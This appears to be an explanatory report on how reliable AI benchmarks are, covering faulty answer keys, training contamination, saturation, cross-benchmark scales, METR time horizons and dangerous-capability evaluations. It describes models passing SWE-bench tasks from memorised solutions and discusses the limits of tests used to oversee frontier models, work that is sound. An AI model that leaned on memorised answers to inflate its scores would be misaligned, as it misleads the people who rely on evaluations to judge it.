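For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. The experts found faults in more than 9% of them. After adjusting for subject size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with 57% of its questions faulty. About a third of all its questions had a wrong answer in the key, and most of the other faulty ones were unclear.

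The share of faulty questions doesn't directly determine the highest score a model can get. If models always lost the mark on faulty virology questions, none could have scored above about 43%, yet the ten models in the comparison scored 55% to 60%. A model can still get the mark on an unclear question if it reads the question as its author did.

Memorisation is another possible reason. In professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues regard this as possible evidence that the models had learned the answer key. The law result could also arise without memorisation, because some questions don't say that US law applies, and a model that assumes it does would often give the official answer.

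When the researchers counted only sound questions, the virology scores rose to between 86% and 93%, and the order of the models changed. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among the same ten models. Its original rank of 16th came from a much longer list of models, so it is not comparable with the new rank.

The new ranking is no more reliable than the old one, because only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound and the ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly. Another change, the fall in GPT-4's human sexuality score from 91% to 43%, is too large for the correction to explain, since about 80 of every 100 questions would have to be faulty.

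Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen tests on which models already did well. They gave the questions to several models and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. They removed 352 of 600 questions from VQA v2.0, a test about images, and 26 of 300 from the school mathematics test GSM8K. The GSM8K share is almost 9%, although their text gives a fault rate of 5%. Their method would miss a wrong key that every model matched, so these counts are minimums.

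On most of the fifteen tests, faults in the questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. Even so, on most of the cleaned tests, none of the leading models of early 2025 answered every question correctly. Several misread a sentence about someone stirring coffee with a pen, where the reader must work out whether the pen or the coffee "got full of ink".

Two models tied at 95% on an original benchmark could therefore have made different numbers of real errors. Cleaning the benchmark reveals those errors, but there are still too few to compare the models. On the 274 GSM8K questions left after cleaning, the exact paired test could distinguish a perfect model only from models with at least six errors.

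Newer models make incorrect answer keys easier to find. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

Agreement between models is a reason to check a key, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) points out that models may lack the same knowledge or misread a question in the same way. The paper reports a manual check of three suspect questions from GPQA Diamond, which found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one.

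### Audits of newer tests

A recent test written by experts can have more faults than MMLU. FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final share with errors as 42%. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of the original 350.

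If all those errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. Several excellent models could then have scored just below 58%, and progress would have seemed to stall even though the test was saturated.

Faults tend to collect among the questions that nobody solves. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys without seeing the other models' answers. The audit covered all 107 questions that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model had solved. Of the auditor's flags, 125 survived a second look. The published counts imply these shares:

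| Questions | Audited | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | at least 55% |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 13% |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | at most 10% |

Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had been tied ended up 0.3 points apart. This was expected because every model had missed about half of the removed questions, and those questions had not separated any pair of models. The auditor was a language model and could make the same mistakes as the models being tested, so the researchers have released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

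People's answers show the same pattern without an AI auditor. The image test VQA v2 has ten human answers for every question. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), questions whose official answer came from at most three of the ten people made up 13% of all questions and 53% of those that every model failed.

Developers can't assume that someone has already made such checks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on eight new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI. The reviewers verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

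### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 reported problems in open-source Python software. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that decide whether its solution passes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three experts had screened each task. By early 2026 it had become a standard measure of programming ability, but the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months.

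OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name, so a working solution with a different name failed.
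- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. If they were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

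A model that had seen the solutions could exceed that limit. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning contained information about this parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini quoted the new code and its line numbers when given little more than a task's ID number.

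Such recall is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The 31 near-impossible tasks give a sense of how large the effect could be, because they are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. Remembered solutions can also hide a difference between models with equal scores. Suppose two models each solve 400 tasks. The first model's total includes 31 faulty tasks it solved from memory, while the second model's tasks are all sound. The first has then solved 88% of the 418 sound tasks, and the second has solved 96%.

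OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Investigators using AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

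The best pass rate on those tasks had nevertheless climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Exposure in training could explain some of these passes, and lenient tests could explain others. The engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little and could accept incomplete work. Faults can therefore raise a score as well as limit it, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% doesn't give a reliable ceiling.

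### Requiring every attempt to be right

Even with a perfect answer key, high scores on single attempts can hide differences in consistency between models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs are in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

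The ordinary score is the share of single attempts that are right. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. If a model was right in *c* of its six runs on a question, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from *c*. Multiplying this chance across the four questions gives the family's score. A single mistake in 24 runs lowers that score from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

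The top five models by strict score had ordinary scores of 96% to 98%, but their strict scores averaged 85.8%. The standard errors grow along with the gaps between models, so a lower average doesn't by itself mean better separation. The last two columns below compare each model with the leader, using standard errors calculated from the published 95% intervals.

| Model | Single attempt (%) | Strict score (%) | Gap to leader, single attempt (standard errors) | Gap to leader, strict (standard errors) |
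|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 ± 1.5 | 92.4 ± 4.3 | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 ± 1.5 | 86.9 ± 5.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 ± 1.5 | 85.8 ± 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 ± 1.6 | 83.4 ± 5.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 6.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The strict score does separate first place from fifth, even at the cutoff of 2.73 standard errors, which allows for comparing the highest and lowest of five models. The gap between first and fourth passes the usual cutoff of 1.96 but not 2.73. Second to fifth place remain tied, with no gap among them above about 1.5 standard errors. Kelly and colleagues don't report paired tests, which might separate more of the models on either score.

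Most of the improvement comes from repeating the same question. If a model has to get each question right four times, but not its variants, first and fifth place are already 2.7 standard errors apart. GPT-6.2 Astra leads because it is unusually consistent. It solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% on all four, so it failed nearly the same 2% each time. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 97.0% at least once and 93.8% on all four.

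The strict score can depend heavily on how long a model reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score falls from 92.4% to 74.3% at its lowest reasoning setting, a drop larger than the gap between first and fifth place, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changes.

A faulty answer key also does more damage under strict scoring. One wrong key among the 544 questions would lower a perfect model's ordinary score by 0.18 points but its strict score by 0.74, because the whole family fails. The researchers had already discarded 115 of 251 candidate families over problems such as ambiguity and inaccurate answers. In one family that they kept, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Reviewers had judged that question clear, but other auditors have found bad keys by checking similarly lopsided results.

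A strict score of 86% may not be below human level. Four people answered each original question once, without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. But Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question more than once.

### Tied on an index but 17 points apart on real work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

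The gap may be less certain than it looks. Mantell and Stewart say an October round had 11 tasks. If the November round was the same size, a 17-point gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-task difference between the two models was below about 25 points.

If the gap is real, the work tasks may reveal a difference in the same ability that the index measures, as a harder exam might. But nothing suggests that the tie on the index comes from a ceiling. Two models can also have equal averages because each is better at different things. Lee found this pattern with two earlier models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Changing the mix of tasks could therefore open a gap between two models with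 similar averages.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work tasks also require a model to gather context, use tools and cope with the complexity of a real job, while ordinary benchmarks often include only what is easy to grade. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. A test with one correct answer per question would rarely expose those weaknesses.

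*Humanity's First Exam* provides the best evidence that the two kinds of test measure different abilities, because it ranks the same two models in the opposite order. If both tests had uncovered the same hidden ability, they should have favoured the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 92.4% and Claude Fable 5.2's was 73.7%, a gap of 18.7 points, or 4.3 standard errors. Refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors explain only about three points of that gap. The gap was wider on questions about images, where the scores were 90% and 62%.

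Epoch AI could test whether the index also fails to show a difference in the abilities it covers by giving both models harder questions of the same types. If Fable led on these, that would mean the existing questions had been too easy to show its lead.

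## How benchmarks have filled up over time

Akhtar and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a benchmark's age and its saturation, but they compared 60 different tests on a single date. Repeated results on the same test show how quickly scores can rise from the bottom of the scale to the top, and how short the test's useful period may be.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model has to explore each game, infer its goal and plan how to reach it.

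| Test | Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Frontier models | under 1% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

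The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the March figure from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

ARC-AGI-2 could not separate the best models at either date. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 120 tasks, so o3's score of 3% means it solved about four. That is too few for the exact paired test to separate o3 even from a model that solved none. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, which leaves only about five tasks unsolved, so no later model can beat it by a statistically significant margin in a single run.

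The test was most informative somewhere between those dates. If all its tasks were equally difficult and ability rose steadily, a rise from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months would mean that ability grew by about 0.37 units a month on the logistic curve. The best model's score would then have stayed between 20% and 80% for only seven or eight months. This is a rough estimate, because real tasks vary in difficulty and progress is uneven. Someone surveying benchmarks in May 2025 would have classed the test as far too hard, and in November 2026 as nearly full.

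Scores in the public ARC Prize contest rose just as fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Contest entries have to run offline and are scored on a separate private set of tasks, so their scores shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as those of commercial models.

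#### One model with and without a ceiling

On ARC-AGI-3, the test setup determined whether a ceiling appeared at all. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both setups at several levels of reasoning effort:

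| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard setup, the score rises with every increase in effort, by 24 points in total. In the adapted setup, all four scores are within 1.5 points of each other and don't consistently rise or fall with effort. Someone who saw only the adapted scores might conclude that effort makes no difference.

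However, costs fall with every increase in effort in both setups, which ARC Prize attributes to the model solving games in fewer actions. This suggests that a second measure can still reveal a difference after scores have reached their limit. The cost differences are small in the adapted setup, though, and at these prices few evaluators would repeat the runs to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

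Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the near-perfect score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, because the harness cannot solve a game by itself. Still, at equal effort the adapted setup added 36 to 60 points, more than most new models add. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, so anyone comparing scores from different dates has to check that the scoring rules match.

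The choice of setup also affects the comparison between the leading models. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted setup is probably closer to how people use the models, but GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 100% in it, so Fable could at best tie, and the test can no longer show which model is better at the games. The standard setup leaves room to rank them, though it partly measures how well they take notes.

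### MMLU and its harder successor

When the best scores on a benchmark get close to the maximum, its users often build a harder version. For *MMLU-Pro* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues tested eight small models on the questions from the knowledge test MMLU and removed every question that more than four models answered correctly. They added harder questions from other sources, raised the number of answer options from four to ten and had experts review the result. The new test has about 12,000 questions.

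Scores were 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, fell from 88.7% to 72.6%. Fewer lucky guesses explain only a little of this drop. If GPT-4o knew about 85% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 88.7% with MMLU's four options and 86.4% with MMLU-Pro's ten. Most of the drop must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

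MMLU-Pro also widened the gap between the strongest models. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about one point on MMLU and nine on MMLU-Pro. Rewording the prompt could move an MMLU score by four or five points, several times the gap between the two models. On MMLU-Pro, rewording moved scores by about two points, much less than the nine-point gap. Chance in the choice of questions was a smaller problem on MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, so even the one-point gap was about 2.5 standard errors.

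MMLU-Pro has also filled up. In *Benchmark Health Index*, the 10th and 90th percentile scores of the 47 models were only slightly more than 12 points apart. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests from its index. The filtering may have made MMLU-Pro fill up sooner. A panel of small models can identify questions that are easy for small models, but many of the questions the panel fails will still be easy for the strongest models.

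### Linking old and new tests on one scale

Replacing a saturated benchmark interrupts the record of progress. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, but neither score shows how a model tested only on MMLU would do on MMLU-Pro. Researchers can relate scores on the two benchmarks by using results from models tested on both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use such overlaps to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, mentioned in the previous section, applies the same method. Its formula resembles the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

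score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the model scores 50%. *α* is the curve's slope, which is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. Ho and colleagues choose the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the known scores. Because only differences between *C* and *D* matter, they fix the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

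An invented example with two tests shows how the link works. To keep it simple, both have a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 2.2 |
| C | – | 80% | 4.0 |

If the old test's difficulty is set at 0, model A's score of 50% puts its capability at 0, and B's 90% puts B's capability at 2.2. B scored only 40% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 0.4 units above B's capability, at 2.6. C scored 80% on the new test, so C's capability is 1.4 units above that difficulty, at 4.0. The formula can compare A with C even though they were never run on the same test, and it predicts that C would score about 98% on the old one. In practice, researchers have to run several models on both tests, because one model is not enough to estimate the new test's slope.

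Ho and colleagues' real data contained 1,324 scores, about a fifth of those possible for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models provide little overlap.

#### What a full test adds to the scale

A test at its ceiling still helps to place older and weaker models, but for a strong model it gives little more than a lower limit on capability. Suppose that B's score on the old test is uncertain by half a point in either direction. The range of possible values for B's capability then spans about 0.1 units if the score is 90%, and 1.1 units if it is 99%. This error carries over into the estimates of the new test's difficulty and of the capability of every model placed through it. The best linking models therefore score in the middle of both tests, and researchers have to test them before the old benchmark fills up.

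Tests that are too hard cause the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks, which few models had done well on yet. Nearly all the scores lay on the flat lower end of the curve, where a large change in difficulty hardly changes the predicted score.

Wrong answer keys can also distort the scale, because the main formula assumes that scores can rise to 100%. If a test with a slope of 1 has a practical ceiling of 94%, a model that gets every sound question right will seem only about 2.8 units above the test's difficulty, however capable it is. If successive models all reached that ceiling, progress would seem to have stopped.

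On the linked scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers also found a change of pace around April 2024, when the yearly gain roughly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units. A single benchmark would show such a change poorly, because its scores level off near the top even if ability rises steadily. But the method is prone to false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

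The scale is much less useful for ranking the leaders. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress at the average rate. GPT-5 scored 2.65 and o3 scored 2.51. On a test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty near those scores, that difference would produce a gap of about 3.5 percentage points, and the test would need roughly 1,600 questions for an observed gap of that size to be statistically significant. The published error bars show how far an estimate can move before the overall fit becomes 5% worse. Because they are not confidence intervals, they don't settle whether GPT-5 was really ahead.

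#### The assumption of a single ability

The formula gives each model a single capability value for everything from mathematics to operating a computer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true but defend it as the simplest version worth trying. The formula predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models. These capability values also explained 85% of the variation in how long a software task each model could complete, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone.

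The main objection comes from Epoch AI's own data. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, as expected if they all measure a general ability. The second gave positive weight to tests of AI agents and negative weight to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Claude.

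This second component was only borderline significant. The analysis also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could make models look more alike than they are. But Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

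Specialisation can bias the links between tests. Suppose the only models that have taken both an old programming test and a new mathematics test are unusually good at programming. Their mathematics scores will be low for their estimated capability, so the new test will look harder than it is, and any model that later does well on it will get a capability estimate that is too high. This bias could easily change the order of models 0.2 units apart, but it matters little over several years, because the best models improve by far more than the differences in their strengths.

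### Measuring models by the length of a task

A different way to keep a long record is to measure difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon for this purpose. They work at METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has a model attempt the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, an analyst fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

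chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *β* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

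The longest tasks in the set impose a ceiling on measured time horizons, even though a time horizon itself has no maximum. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half lies beyond most of the data, so the analyst has to extrapolate.

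By early 2026, METR's task set was nearly saturated, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is less than half of it. A ceiling makes the interval lopsided in this way because success on shorter tasks shows that a model's horizon is not low, but only failure on long tasks can show that it is not higher. The whole interval covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at one doubling every four months.

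METR therefore added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes and a doubling time of about seven months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months would require doubling every four months, roughly consistent with the new estimate, although the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

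The new tasks raised the ceiling at the cost of less certain task lengths. METR relies on experts' estimates for some tasks that it could not time reliably, and Cotra notes that this is more common among the long ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times:

- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
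- Confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If the error moved every horizon by the same factor, the order of the models and the doubling time would not change. It would be more serious if the people who timed the harder tasks were more skilled, because long tasks would then seem shorter than they should, and the error would grow as models improved. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether this happened.

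Multiplying task length by the same factor can raise difficulty by different amounts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress early in the record could be partly due to the similar difficulty of tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

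Longer tasks still need answers that someone can check. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such a task has plenty of headroom, as do the work tasks on which Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's employee standard. But if every model's designs are useless, the task separates the leading models no better than a test on which they all score 100%.

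### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators also use tests to argue that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, such as AI research without human help. They choose tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity, so a model that fails them despite serious efforts to get its best performance probably can't do the activity itself.

A test can rule out a dangerous capability only when a model scores low. Suppose that any model capable of the dangerous activity would solve at least 80% of a 100-task test. If a model solves 40%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 31% to 50%, so the test rules the capability out. If it solves 95%, the interval runs from 89% to 98%, and the model may or may not have the capability, because the real activity could require skills that the test leaves out. A later model that solves 96% could be slightly or far more capable. The test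 stopped being useful for ruling out the capability at 80%, well before scores reached the top.

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. It still occasionally misread complicated instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a separate open-ended research task. But METR could not set an upper limit from these results and said that doing so with tests alone would require more hard tasks.

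METR relied on other evidence to judge Mythos 5. The results fitted the trend from earlier models, and a small amount of further information from Anthropic was consistent with this. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research on frontier projects lasting several weeks. The model's visible mistakes support this conclusion. The argument from the trend is weaker, because evaluators most need a test when a model departs from the trend, and tasks that can't bound a model's ability may not reveal a sudden jump. Trends can also change quickly. By November, according to Newsroom America, a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

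METR (2026) relied even less on tests in its contribution to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one optimisation task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire that Anthropic completed and an interview with Anthropic researchers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

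An optimisation task can avoid a ceiling because a better model can keep improving the result. But a single task covers only a small part of research and can't show whether a model chooses worthwhile questions. Questionnaires and interviews can cover more, since staff see how the model performs on real projects over weeks. However, they have no standard error, outsiders can't repeat them, and in this case the answers came from the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.
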